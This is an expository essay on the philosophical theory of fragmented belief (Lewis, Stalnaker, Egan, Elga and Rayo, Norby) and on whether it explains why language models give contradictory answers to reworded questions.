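# Fragmented Belief as a Model of Context-Dependent Knowledge in Language Models

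## What is fragmented belief, and what in language models does it try to explain?

Fragmented belief is an idea from the philosophy of mind about how people can contradict themselves without noticing. It holds that a person's beliefs are divided into separate sets, called fragments, and that a fragment that guides behaviour in some circumstances may have no influence in others. Two fragments can disagree for years if nothing activates both at once. The idea is relevant to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which also contradict themselves when the form of a question changes.

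Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, documented a clear case in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model of 2025. They asked it whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro. The river is in India and the Salar is a salt flat in Argentina, and the model correctly answered No in 198 of 200 runs. When they asked whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, the correct answer was Yes, but the model answered No in 126 of 200 runs. The prompts told the model to reason step by step before answering. For the original question, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, which implies that the salt flat is farther south. For the reversed question, it reasoned that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, which would also invalidate its reasoning for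 the original question.

*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026), which tests nine open models, gives a simpler example. Given a text about somebody who wants to bring a small-claims action against a national chain, a model answers Yes to both "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?"

How often this happens varies widely between models. Arcuschin and colleagues tested models on 4,834 pairs of reversed questions. They counted a pair as a failure only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched the model's overall lean towards Yes or No on that group of questions. GPT-4o-mini failed on 13.49% of the pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2.17%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short allowance for reasoning on 0.04% (two pairs). Newer models still change some answers under a wider range of rewordings. In *When Judges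 Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions altered in up to ten ways, including paraphrase, translation and reordered options. Answers were highly consistent in about 90% of cases, but 60% of the wrong answers were among the consistent ones. Fragmentation therefore has to explain only a minority of a model's answers, and a smaller problem than its errors as a whole.

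### Lewis on Nassau Street

The standard human example is David Lewis's account, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), of his own former beliefs about Princeton, where he taught philosophy. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. "Roughly" here means to within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs cannot all be true. The first two imply that the street and the railroad differ in direction by at least 50 degrees, while the third implies that they differ by at most 20.

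Lewis told the story in an argument about logic. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every conclusion. If his beliefs had formed one inconsistent set, and he had believed whatever followed from it, he would have believed everything, which he plainly did not. Some logicians avoid this problem by weakening the rules of inference so that a contradiction no longer implies everything. Lewis kept the classical rules and instead proposed that his beliefs were divided into separate fragments.

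*Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) describes how Lewis would act on these beliefs. When someone on Nassau Street asks him the way north, he points across the street. When someone asks him on the train, he points along the tracks. Wherever he is, he says that the street and the railroad run parallel, and he walks at right angles to one to reach the other. He acts as if the street runs east-west, the railroad runs north-south, and the two are parallel. A consistent set of beliefs must leave out at least one of these, so it cannot explain all of his behaviour. Without the belief that the street runs east-west, for instance, he has no reason to point across it.

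Although Lewis's beliefs were inconsistent, Egan argues that a single inconsistent set of beliefs does not fit his behaviour either. Lewis did not act like a man who thinks that Princeton has an impossible geometry, and it is hard to say what such a man would do. He behaved sensibly on the street, in line with one possible layout of the town, and sensibly on the train, in line with another. The problem lies in using a single set to account for both, and allowing that set to be inconsistent does not solve it.

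Separate fragments account for both. One fragment guided him on Nassau Street and contained the beliefs that the street ran east-west and that the railroad was parallel to it. The other guided him on the train and contained the beliefs that the railroad ran north-south and that the street was parallel to it. Both fragments included the belief that the two were parallel, and each was consistent on its own. Lewis counted something as true according to his beliefs if it was true according to at least one fragment. He therefore believed each of the three claims but not their conjunction, because no fragment contained all three. Ordinary inference still worked as long as he took his premises from a single fragment.

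The account makes a prediction that one could check. Suppose, as Egan does for simplicity, that the directions are exact. Then the fragment that guides Lewis on the train implies that Nassau Street runs north-south, so he should have given that answer if somebody on the train had asked him about the street. The theory allows contradictions between fragments but assumes that a person draws the connections within each one. Once Lewis noticed the conflict, he immediately came to think that both the street and the railroad run roughly northeast-southwest. He kept the belief that they were parallel and gave up the other two.

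How to divide a person's beliefs into fragments depends on the behaviour in question. Aaron Norby's critical paper *Against Fragmentation* retells Lewis's story with a man called Magellan, who sometimes gives directions that fit both of his beliefs about compass direction and at other times gives directions that fit his belief that the two streets are parallel. The natural division here puts the compass beliefs in one fragment and the parallel belief in another, which is not how Lewis divided his own beliefs. The three beliefs have much the same content in both stories, but different ones guide behaviour together, so evidence for fragments has to be evidence about how beliefs are used.

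### One map or an atlas

Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, uses the name Unified Picture for the assumption that Lewis's case challenges, and notes its large role in epistemic logic, Bayesian epistemology and decision theory. On the unified picture, one body of belief underlies everything an agent does. A theorist may represent it as a set of possible worlds (all the ways things might be, as far as the agent is concerned), as a set of sentences, or as a function that assigns each claim a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. In every version the beliefs are, as Egan puts it, "always on". If a belief explains one action, it must be available to explain all the others. The fragmented picture drops that requirement. Egan borrows a comparison from Seth Yalcin to describe it. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had called belief a map by which we steer, and Yalcin proposed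 an atlas instead, from which we choose one map or another. A full description of a mind then has to include when the agent uses each map, as well as what the maps show. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo formalize this with what they call access tables.

Fragmentation also covers cases with no contradiction, and one of these is closer to the behaviour of language models than Lewis's walk through Princeton. Egan imagines a woman, Lucille, who has seen *The Sound of Music*. If someone asks her for the name of the youngest von Trapp child, she hesitates and says that she does not know. If someone asks whether the name was Gretl, she says yes, of course. Both questions call for the same information and differ only in form. A single credence cannot explain both replies, because a high one would not fit her hesitation and a low one would not fit her confident yes. Fragmentationists say that Lucille has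 the information but that its availability depends on the elicitation condition, their term for the circumstance that calls on information.

### Belief as disposition and belief as representation

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and the disagreement affects what a fragment could be. On what Norby calls the classical view, to believe something is to have a standing tendency (a disposition) to reason and behave as if it were true, or in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were. The evidence for a belief is then the pattern of what a person does and would do, and a fragment is a coherent part of that pattern.

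The other understanding is that a belief is something the mind stores and retrieves, like a memory. Whether a memory comes to mind depends on cues. Norby gives the example of a person who cannot name Oregon's capital unprompted but can after seeing its first letters. Beliefs would then be fragmented because of how the mind organises what it stores, or because of which cues retrieve which items. Lewis did not choose between the two understandings, and thought that either the storage or the use of his beliefs might keep them from appearing all at once.

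The same choice arises for language models. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein treat internal representations and dispositions to act as separate grounds for saying a model has beliefs, and focus mostly on representations. If beliefs are dispositions, Gemini's answers about the river and the salt flat are direct evidence about what it believes, since producing answers is most of what a chatbot does. If beliefs are stored representations, the answers are indirect evidence, because the model might store both locations correctly but fail to use that information when it answers.

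Contradictory answers can also be taken to show that a model has no belief on the matter. Donald Davidson and Lewis himself both held that a subject's beliefs must largely cohere before it makes sense to speak of beliefs at all, and this requirement is part of the background to *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) build a similar requirement into one of their definitions for language models. To believe a claim in this strong sense, a model must assign it high confidence, believe everything that follows from it, and believe nothing that rules it out. This definition turns the unified picture into a test, which a model fails for any claim on which it contradicts itself. Much research on models has used a far weaker standard, under which a model knows a fact if it correctly completes one sentence, such as "The capital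 of Germany is". Fierro and colleagues point out that a model might answer Berlin there and Hamburg when the sentence is reworded. Fragmentation is a middle position that requires coherence only within a fragment, so a speaker who is inconsistent overall can still have beliefs.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of numerical weights that together turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how the weights are set in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the network over a body of text, often trillions of words long, and gradually adjusts the weights so that the network gives more probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. Developers then fine-tune the network by adjusting the weights further on a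 smaller, more selective set of material, such as example conversations and replies that people have ranked. The weights do not change during ordinary use.

When Arcuschin and colleagues put their two questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same weights produced both answers, and only the prompt, the text that the model receives, differed by design. Even the notes from earlier chats that some products supply reach the model as part of the prompt. The prompt and its form are therefore the elicitation condition for a language model. Because the weights stay the same, a model is a much cleaner subject than Lewis, who could have learned something from a street map between the train and Nassau Street.

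Contradictory answers can also arise by chance. The network outputs a list of probabilities for the next token, and a program draws one token from the list, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers on different runs, so rates over many runs are better evidence than a single contradictory pair. A consistent model that answers No to the river question 99% of the time should answer No to the reversed question about 1% of the time, and Gemini's 63% is far too high to be due to chance. The probability of the word "Yes" also may not match the model's credence, because a model may favour "Yes" in questions of a certain form, whatever their subject.

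Researchers can also look inside the network. As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations, and researchers can train a small statistical model, called a probe, to predict some piece of information from them. Arcuschin and colleagues did this with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Using activations from before any reasoning, their best probe predicted how often the model would answer Yes to a given type of question, and it accounted for about two thirds of the variation between types. Millière and Buckner stress that such a correlation shows that the information is present in the activations, and that only an experiment that alters the activations can show that the model relies on it.

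Language models also raise a problem that Lewis's case does not. The same weights can serve many conversations at once, and it is not obvious whether the believer would be the trained network, the network together with one conversation, or a character it plays across many conversations. A contradiction between two conversations might therefore be a disagreement between two believers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) takes up the question of what the believer is, and its experiments found that the beliefs one would infer from a model's answers shift as the model deliberates.

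### Two questions

Arcuschin and colleagues considered whether rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls, an explanation of their results that would suit a fragmentationist. Their data partly fit this explanation. In about half of the contradictory pairs (the median over the eight models with enough pairs to analyse), the model cited different facts in the two versions but otherwise kept the same line of argument. In a further 18%, it used the same facts but argued differently, which recall cannot explain. They favour another explanation, in which the form of the question inclines the model towards Yes or No and the model then composes reasons to fit. They compare this to motivated reasoning in people.

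Each account raises a question that needs a longer answer. One is whether fragmentation explains the conflicting answers of language models or only restates that they conflict. The other concerns self-deception, which has long puzzled philosophers because it seems to require believing and disbelieving the same thing at once. A model can appear to be in that state when it produces a fluent argument for an answer that its other answers contradict. Does that appearance go away if the conflicting answers come from separate fragments?

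## How do philosophers model a mind whose beliefs conflict?

Lewis described his beliefs as divided into fragments to explain how they could contradict each other without his believing everything. Robert Stalnaker proposed the same idea in *Inquiry* (1984) to help solve a different problem. His theory of belief implied that everybody knows all of mathematics. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo later developed Stalnaker's proposal into a model of what information a person can use and when, and then into a theory of rational choice for people whose beliefs conflict.

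### Stalnaker's problem

For Stalnaker, a belief is a state that depends on how things are. Under ideal conditions, a person believes that it is raining only if it is raining, and because it is. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023) explains why this theory fits the model of a belief state as a set of possible worlds. In that model, a person believes a claim if it is true in every world in the set.

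If p entails q, then q is true in every world where p is true, so the possible-worlds model implies that anyone who believes p also believes q, however long the proof. A necessary truth, such as a theorem of arithmetic, is true in all worlds, so the model implies that everyone believes it. But a first-year student can accept the basic axioms of arithmetic without believing Fermat's Last Theorem, which plausibly follows from them. Philosophers call this mismatch the problem of logical omniscience.

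Part of Stalnaker's answer was that a student who cannot tell that a complicated formula is a logical truth does not know that this string of symbols expresses a truth. That the string expresses a truth is a contingent fact about words, since the symbols could have meant something else. Stalnaker saw that this was not enough, because the student may know that each axiom of a logical system expresses a truth and that its rules lead only from truths to truths. These are also facts about words, and together they imply that every theorem of the system expresses a truth. If a single set of worlds represented everything the student believes, he would already recognize every theorem.

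Stalnaker therefore allowed a person to be in several stable belief states, or fragments, at once, each guiding behaviour in its own kind of situation. Each fragment is still a set of worlds, so it is consistent and includes all its own consequences, but a person can miss a conclusion whose premises lie in different fragments. Bjerring and Tang give the example of someone who believes in one fragment that it is raining, and in another that if it rains, AC Milan's game will be cancelled. Each fragment still contains worlds in which the game goes ahead, so he has not concluded that it will be cancelled. In the same way, a student may know all the axioms and rules of a system but never have them together in one fragment.

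### When division helps

Egan argued in *Seeing and Believing* (2008) that fragmentation, though it can look like a defect, can also limit the damage from false beliefs. His argument concerns people whose senses, as Elga and Rayo put it in *Fragmentation and information access* (2019), are less than perfectly reliable and yet sometimes produce belief immediately. Suppose a man glimpses a colleague across a station and at once believes that she is there, although he has good evidence that she is in Peru. If his beliefs formed one consistent body, the mistake would replace the well-supported belief and affect everything he went on to infer about her. If his beliefs are fragmented, the mistake may make him wave across the platform while his other beliefs about her stay the same. It would be better still to have no false belief, but he can't always avoid one when his eyes sometimes mislead him.

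Egan adds the case of a student whose philosophy class convinces her that nothing causes anything. She cannot play billiards on that basis, so it may be reasonable for her to let the philosophical belief guide what she says in the seminar and her ordinary beliefs guide the game afterwards. But fragmentation can also be a serious handicap, as it is for a driver who can recall Baltimore's streets only when he is in New Brunswick, and New Brunswick's only when he is in Baltimore.

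### Questions and conditions

Stalnaker's "kinds of situation" need spelling out, and Seth Yalcin proposes that people believe things relative to questions. He treats a question as a partition, which divides all the possibilities into non-overlapping groups, one for each answer. The question "What was the name of the youngest von Trapp child?" divides them into one group for each possible name, while "Was her name Gretl?" divides them into two. On this kind of model, Lucille could have a settled answer to the yes-or-no question but not to the open one.

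Elga and Rayo index information more broadly, to any situation in which a person has to choose what to do or say. They start with the reverse phone book, which lists entries by number instead of by name. Computer hackers prized it in the early 1980s, before people could look up numbers online. A hacker who had only a number could find the owner's name, then call and use the name to win the owner's confidence. The ordinary phone book contains the same listings, but a hacker would have to read through hundreds of pages to find out who has the number 545-3899. Elga and Rayo call information accessible when it is immediately available, and the same information can be accessible for one purpose and not for another.

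Human memory behaves in much the same way. Elga and Rayo's character Jack rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks him for the name of the person in 23-H, he groans and says that he knows it, but he cannot recall it.

To build an access table for Jack, a theorist lists the elicitation conditions he might face and writes next to each one the information he can use there:

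| Elicitation condition | Information accessible in that condition |
|---|---|
| Someone gives Jack a name and asks for the apartment | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
| Someone gives Jack an apartment and asks for the name | No relevant information |

A full table would have many more rows. Together with Jack's desires, this table predicts what he will do, on the assumption that he uses the information in the current row to get what he wants. He can write the right apartment number on a letter to Beatrice Ogden, but he cannot call her name through the door of 23-H.

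Without the left-hand column, Jack poses the same difficulty as Lucille. Whether or not we say he believes that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden, we get one of his answers wrong. Someone could reply that Jack has no belief until he hears her name, and then quickly forms one. Elga and Rayo ask what about Jack, before he hears the name, explains why it produces the belief so easily. The natural answer is that he has a memory he can recall in some conditions but not others, which reintroduces the conditions that the left-hand column listed.

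Conditions can also differ in how a person has to respond. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with visual agnosia, a disorder of visual recognition, who cannot report the angle of a slot in front of her or turn a card to match it. When asked to put the card in the slot, she turns it correctly as she reaches out. Cyclists even hold contrary information under different conditions. To turn right, a rider typically begins by steering left. Every competent cyclist uses this fact, but most would say the opposite when explaining how to ride.

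### Why "believes both" is not enough

Elga and Rayo's clearest case of conflict is a witness to a crime. She confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces from police lineups, but when she works with a sketch artist, she confidently produces a fat face with no beard. What does she believe about the beard when she is at home and not thinking about the crime?

If we say that she believes he had one, we wrongly predict a bearded sketch. If we say that she believes he had none, we wrongly predict that she will pick clean-shaven men. Nor is she unsure, because then she would hesitate, and she never does. The remaining option is to say that she believes both, or that she is confused about the matter. Elga and Rayo answer this with another witness whose habits are the reverse of hers. He picks clean-shaven men from lineups and describes a bearded man to the artist. "Believes both" fits him just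 as well, although the two of them would act differently in every lineup and every sketching session. An access table separates them, because it records which description guides the witness in which condition:

| Elicitation condition | Original witness | Reversed witness |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the man out of a lineup | Bearded | No beard |
| Helping to make a sketch | No beard | Bearded |

The same point holds for any speaker that contradicts itself, including a language model. Saying that a model both affirms and denies a fact leaves out which prompts produce which answer, and nobody can predict its next answer without that information.

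### From rows to beliefs

Elga and Rayo reject the view that a person believes whatever is accessible on at least one row of the table, though Lewis and Stalnaker both said something like this about fragments. A case in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) shows their reason most clearly. A woman doing a crossword has to fill the blanks in "_ _ _ _ M T". She knows that "dreamt" is an English word and how to spell it, but it does not occur to her, so she leaves the blanks empty.

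The row for this condition can explain why she writes nothing only if it gives a low probability to the claim that "dreamt" is a word with that spelling, and so a high probability to its negation. If a high probability on one row were enough for confidence, she would be confident both that "dreamt" is a word with that spelling and that it is not. This is absurd, because she has no tendency to deny that it is. Requiring a high probability on every row also fails, since it implies that she is not confident about "dreamt" even though she would spell it correctly in an essay.

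Elga and Rayo's looser alternative is to ascribe a belief to a fragmented person when her access table predicts enough of the dispositions that go with that belief. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge, for example, will say so, go to the fridge when she wants one, offer beer to a thirsty guest, and be surprised to find none. Elga and Rayo do not say how many dispositions are enough, and they call the relation between tables and beliefs messy. On this test, the crossword solver believes that "dreamt" is a word, and the witness has no clear belief about the beard either way. A language model would not pass the test just by answering one prompt correctly, or fail it just by giving one wrong answer.

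### How many rows?

A theorist could give Jack a separate row for every wording of every question, and for each day of the week. The table would then fit everything he did, but only by listing his reactions one at a time, which is the core of the charge that fragmentation is trivial. Elga and Rayo want the conditions to be fine enough to account for as many of a person's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough that the table remains a reasonably systematic description. They leave open whether each person has one correct table or whether theorists should simply choose the most useful one.

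Elga and Rayo's access tables are neutral about how the brain works. A row need not correspond to a module or a store in the brain, and information can be accessible without having been written down anywhere in advance. Elga and Rayo borrow Rohit Parikh's comparison to a customer who wants a book quickly and does not care whether the seller takes it from a warehouse or prints it on demand. They also imagine a bar full of alien species with very different brains, where a theorist could still say that two of the drinkers have the same information in the same condition. Someone can therefore draw up an access table for a language model without first deciding whether the model stores facts in anything like the way people do. However, the table alone does not explain what makes one condition work differently from another.

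### Credences and bets

So far each row has contained plain information. In the fuller theory, each row contains a credence function that is coherent on its own. P_c is the function on the row for condition c. Elga and Rayo propose that a person in condition c should choose the option with the highest expected utility according to P_c. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the table has only one row, this rule is the same as ordinary decision theory.

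To see what the rule permits, suppose an agent has credence 0.9 in a claim p when asked an open question about the matter, and 0.2 when asked to verify p. A dealer has a ticket that pays 1 if p is true and nothing if it is false.

The dealer begins with the open question and offers the ticket for 0.60. The agent values it at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90, so it buys, with an expected gain of 0.30. The dealer then asks the agent to verify p and offers to buy the ticket back for 0.40. The agent now values it at 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.20, so it sells, with an expected gain of 0.20. The agent has paid 0.60, received 0.40, and no longer holds a ticket, so it has lost 0.20 whether p is true or false.

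An agent with a single credence x could not lose in this way, because it buys only at or below x and sells only at or above x. It would therefore never buy at 0.60 and then sell at 0.40. The fragmented agent accepts any purchase price below 0.90 and any sale price above 0.20, so the dealer could take nearly 0.70 from it each time they repeated the two trades.

Such a loss is not always a mistake, since someone can rationally buy shares and then sell them for less after bad news. This loss is odd because no news arrives between the trades. Anyone who knew the agent's access table could foresee the loss before the first trade, and could cause it just by choosing how to ask.

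Under Elga and Rayo's rule, each trade is rational, because the rule evaluates each choice using the row that is active at the time. It doesn't evaluate the two trades together. Egan writes that fragmentationists have barely explored how fragmented states help make actions rational, and calls Elga and Rayo's work a helpful start. Much remains to be done, since a theory of rational choice ought to address an agent that predictably gives money away, as in this example.

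### Logic inside a row

Elga and Rayo developed the theory to describe rational people who are not perfect logicians. In their opening example, Professor Moriarty threatens to explode a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. It is obviously rational for him to look, but standard decision theory implies otherwise because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Watson would already be certain of the solution, so he would gain nothing from the small effort of looking.

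The simplest repair would be to drop the requirement that credences be coherent. But then Watson could also be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, and no sensible person who understands "and" would be. A better theory would require him to respect obvious entailments and let him miss the difficult ones. Elga and Rayo show that no single credence function can meet this demand. To respect the entailment from A to B is to be at least as confident of B as of A. Suppose that A1 obviously entails A2, that A2 obviously entails A3, and so on to An. If Watson respects each step, then his credences satisfy

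q(A1) ≤ q(A2) ≤ … ≤ q(An),

so he also respects the entailment from A1 to An. Many proofs reach surprising conclusions by obvious steps, so he would have to accept the surprising conclusions too.

With several rows, the obvious steps can lie on different rows. Elga and Rayo call a sentence salient when the person is attending to it, and they require each row to be coherent only about the sentences that are salient in its condition and their simplest combinations. For salient sentences A and B, the row must satisfy

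- P(not A) = 1 − P(A)
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)
- P(A and B) ≤ P(A), and P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

They call this local coherence. A person can satisfy it on every row and still miss a distant consequence, because no single row contains all the steps needed to reach it. Elga and Rayo use this idea to describe the logician Gottlob Frege, who understood the system he had invented but did not see that it was inconsistent until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902.

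The theory also describes how people work things out. Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a long sentence about sun and wind is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson has not yet attended to its parts. The bet looks worth taking if he gives the sentence more than a 5% chance. Before deciding, he works through the parts. He learns a little from each one about when the whole sentence would be true, and he adds this to every row of his table. Eventually every row gives the sentence a probability of zero, and he declines the bet. Elga and Rayo treat his choices about whether to keep thinking and what to think about next like any other choices, which are rational if they maximize expected utility. The theorist applies this test, and Watson does not have to calculate anything himself.

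This kind of thinking makes a person's beliefs more unified, and Elga and Rayo hold that rational people often have to do it. But it may not help the agent with the ticket, because Watson spreads only logical information across his rows. If p is an ordinary fact, such as the position of a river, an agent can be locally coherent on both rows, reason as Watson does, and still have a credence in p of 0.9 on one row and 0.2 on the other.

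Local coherence is also too strict in places, as Elga and Rayo acknowledge. Suppose a poker player is thinking about whether the next card will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. She correctly gives a probability of 4/52 to an ace, 13/52 to a heart, and 1/52 to the ace of hearts. Local coherence then requires her to give exactly 16/52 to "an ace or a heart". Elga and Rayo accept that a sensible player might not have worked this out, and they expect that no neat formula will capture what people find obvious.

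### Omniscience within a fragment

Bjerring and Tang argue that fragments do not solve the problem that Stalnaker introduced them to solve. Suppose that, within one fragment, a person knows the premises of a long, valid proof and every rule it uses. That fragment is a set of worlds, and the premises are true and the rules hold in every one of them. The first line that follows is then true in all those worlds, and so is each later line, including the conclusion. The person therefore knows the conclusion in that fragment, however hard the proof. Two premises and the rules for two logical connectives are enough to generate extremely complicated theorems.

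Bjerring and Tang think that defenders of fragments would give up too much by saying that nobody ever has a few premises and rules in the same fragment. The theory could then no longer predict that someone who believes "Rome is hot" and "If Rome is hot, there are many fountains in Rome" will draw the obvious conclusion, and Elga and Rayo set out to preserve that sort of competence.

Elga and Rayo's model has some protection against this objection, because a row has to get the logic right only for salient sentences and need not contain any rule in general form. Their results show that if every row treated "and", "or" and "not" correctly for all sentences, the agent would be logically omniscient about the logic of those words. The dispute is therefore about whether an ordinary person can know a rule in general form in a single condition. Bjerring and Tang say that first-year logic students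 plainly do, and that it would be ad hoc to deny it. They also doubt that salience can explain why people miss logical consequences. If a person is attending to two sentences and to the rule for joining sentences with "and", it is hard to see why a slightly longer combination of the same two sentences should not be salient too.

The most promising reply uses Elga and Rayo's view that belief belongs to the whole table, not to any one row. Knowing a rule would then mean applying it correctly in most conditions, and no row would have to contain the rule in general form. A referee suggested something similar to Bjerring and Tang, who answered that the suggestion needs an account of how fragments combine and doesn't explain why a person could not also know the rule as a single fact. Their answer seems right about the logic student, whom the model still cannot describe. It is a much smaller problem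 for the accounts of Jack and the witness, who do not fail at deduction.

Other critics start from ordinary thinking. In his 2004 blog post *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes choosing the worse of two chess moves even though he knows the rules and the position of the pieces, which together settle which move is better. If fragmentation were the whole explanation, he would have had to ignore either the rules or the position while choosing, but he took both into account. In a later post, *Logical omniscience*, he writes that fragmentation looks more promising than rival theories that add impossible worlds, but is still a crude simplification. People can usually put two or three facts together and act on the result but fail when they need seven or eight, and separate fragments do not explain why the number should matter.

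*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* develops an alternative from one of Stalnaker's examples. Imagine a machine that receives two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together, their states determine whether the sum is odd or even, but nothing the machine does depends on the sum until someone adds a third component that compares the other two. The original machine lacks a processing step. Similarly, a device that tests pairs of formulas could detect that A entails B and that B entails C but miss that A entails C, because it cannot compute that comparison. This explanation fits Schwarz's chess player well, since he has all the facts in view but cannot calculate far enough. It fits the witness less well, because a missing step would explain why she failed to reach a conclusion, whereas she reaches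 two and is confident of each.

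## Does talk of fragments explain conflicting behaviour or only redescribe it?

Schwarz and others doubt that fragments explain why people miss conclusions. Norby's objection is more basic because it applies even to Lewis and the witness, who seem to be good examples of fragmentation. He argues that calling such people fragmented only restates that they act on a belief at some times and not at others.

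In one of Egan's cases, a friend of his was watching a film at home when a storm cut the power. The friend went upstairs to check email instead, and realised the mistake only when the computer would not turn on. The friend knew that computers need electricity. A fragmentationist will say that this belief was in a fragment that was inactive when the friend decided to go upstairs. But the only evidence that it was inactive is that the friend went upstairs.

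### An empty law

On the classical view, people are disposed to act as if their beliefs are true. This does not fit Magellan, whose beliefs about the streets guide him only some of the time. Norby considers how a fragmentationist might amend the view to cover him, and calls the result the Fragmented Belief Law: if you believe that p, and the fragment containing that belief is active, you will be disposed to reason and behave as if p is true. The change looks small. To predict what people will do, we now have to know when each fragment is active as well as what they believe.

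The trouble is the word "active". According to Norby, fragmentationists have no account of what makes a fragment active except that its beliefs are guiding behaviour. To say that beliefs guide a person's behaviour is to say that the person is disposed to act as if they are true. On that definition, the law amounts to the claim that someone who is disposed to act as if a fragment's beliefs are true, including p, is disposed to act as if p is true. This is correct, but it can't predict anything.

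Psychologists have a more substantial notion of activation, which they can study separately from the behaviour it leads to. If fragmentationists borrowed it, their law would have content but would probably be false, because people often activate a piece of knowledge and then don't use it. Fragmentationists could instead list the actual conditions in which people use particular beliefs. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, notes that Christopher Cherniak, an early defender of fragments, suggested looking for these conditions in the study of memory. Norby answers that all the predictions would then come from the findings about memory, and fragments would add nothing to them.

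### Belief and mere acceptance

A fragmentationist might settle for a weaker claim, that anyone who believes p will behave as if p in some circumstances. Norby objects that this is also true of people who do not believe p. He uses an example from Stalnaker, in which someone complains that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. The listener knows that the tooth is not gold, but behaves as if it is for the rest of the conversation, to keep it moving. Stalnaker calls this attitude acceptance. The weaker claim therefore fits the listener as well as it fits a believer. It also fits people who are pretending, or assuming something for the sake of argument.

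The classical view can distinguish the two attitudes because it requires a believer to act on a belief across a wide range of circumstances. But as Norby admits, the classical view offers no account of the Magellan case, so his argument leaves the original problem unsolved.

The objection is strongest against Lewis and Stalnaker, who held that a single fragment was enough for belief. It is weaker against Elga and Rayo, who require more of the behaviour that goes with a belief. On their view, a listener who treats the tooth as gold in only one conversation would not count as believing that it is gold.

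### One memory at a time

Norby argues that fragments do not line up with the divisions in memory that psychologists recognise. There is good evidence, for example, that one memory system handles facts about living things and another handles facts about inanimate things such as tools. Norby imagines a woman who believes that octopuses have eight legs, that octopuses are not arachnids, and that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus may bring the facts about octopuses to mind but not her ideas about spiders, so she never notices the conflict. All these beliefs are about animals and belong to the same memory system, so the boundary between her fragments would have to fall within that system.

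Whether a person recalls something depends on how recently and how often they have recalled it before, and on whether there is a suitable cue. These factors can differ between memories, even within one system. Norby also rejects the idea that fragments are networks of associated memories, since two memories may share some cues but not others. If each memory responds to its own set of cues, it is hard to see why we should talk about batches.

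### Fragments or access?

*Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind*, a chapter on people whose unreflective reactions conflict with the views they profess, similarly argues that fragments do not explain the conflict. Suppose that such a person has an egalitarian belief in one fragment and a prejudiced belief in another. If beliefs are dispositions, this only restates that the person tends to speak one way and react another. If beliefs are stored representations, the account may succeed, but then differences in which representations the person can access explain the conflict, and the fragments add nothing. The chapter favours an account that uses stored representations, context and emotion, without fragments.

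Some philosophers who believe in fragments agree that some accounts of them only redescribe conflicting behaviour. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) say that the account given by Elga, Egan and Rayo restates the data, and argue that only separately stored representations can explain why the conflict persists.

The second half of the dilemma is less convincing, because limited access and fragmentation need not be competing explanations. In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) see no important difference between opening one of two databases at a time and reaching only half of a single database at a time. They add that they have no idea what evidence would show whether a mind searches badly or organises its information badly. This seems a fair reply as long as people lose or gain access to half a database at a time. If they gain access to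 one item at a time, as when the first letters of "Salem" bring back the name of Oregon's capital, their access is limited but there are no fragments.

The important question is whether beliefs become available in batches, which Norby's argument against the Fragmented Belief Law overlooks. His version of the law concerns a single belief, p, and for a single belief it is empty. But a fragment contains several beliefs, and seeing a person act on one of them should tell us something about the rest. Egan makes this kind of prediction about what Lewis would say of Nassau Street while on the train, and it could turn out to be false.

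Dividing an agent's beliefs into fragments does more than redescribe its behaviour if it lets us predict what the agent will do in new conditions. Suppose we observe an agent with twenty beliefs in ten conditions. If each belief varies independently, we need 200 entries to record which beliefs guide the agent in which conditions. If the beliefs fall into two fragments, and one fragment is active in each condition, we need only thirty: twenty to assign each belief to a fragment and ten to record which fragment is active. In an eleventh condition, seeing the agent act on one belief would then be enough to predict which of the other nineteen would also guide it.

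### Claiming less

Elga and Rayo cite Norby and answer that access tables explain behaviour in a limited sense. One way to explain facts is to show that they are instances of a pattern. The two rows of the witness's table cover every lineup and every session with a sketch artist, including future ones.

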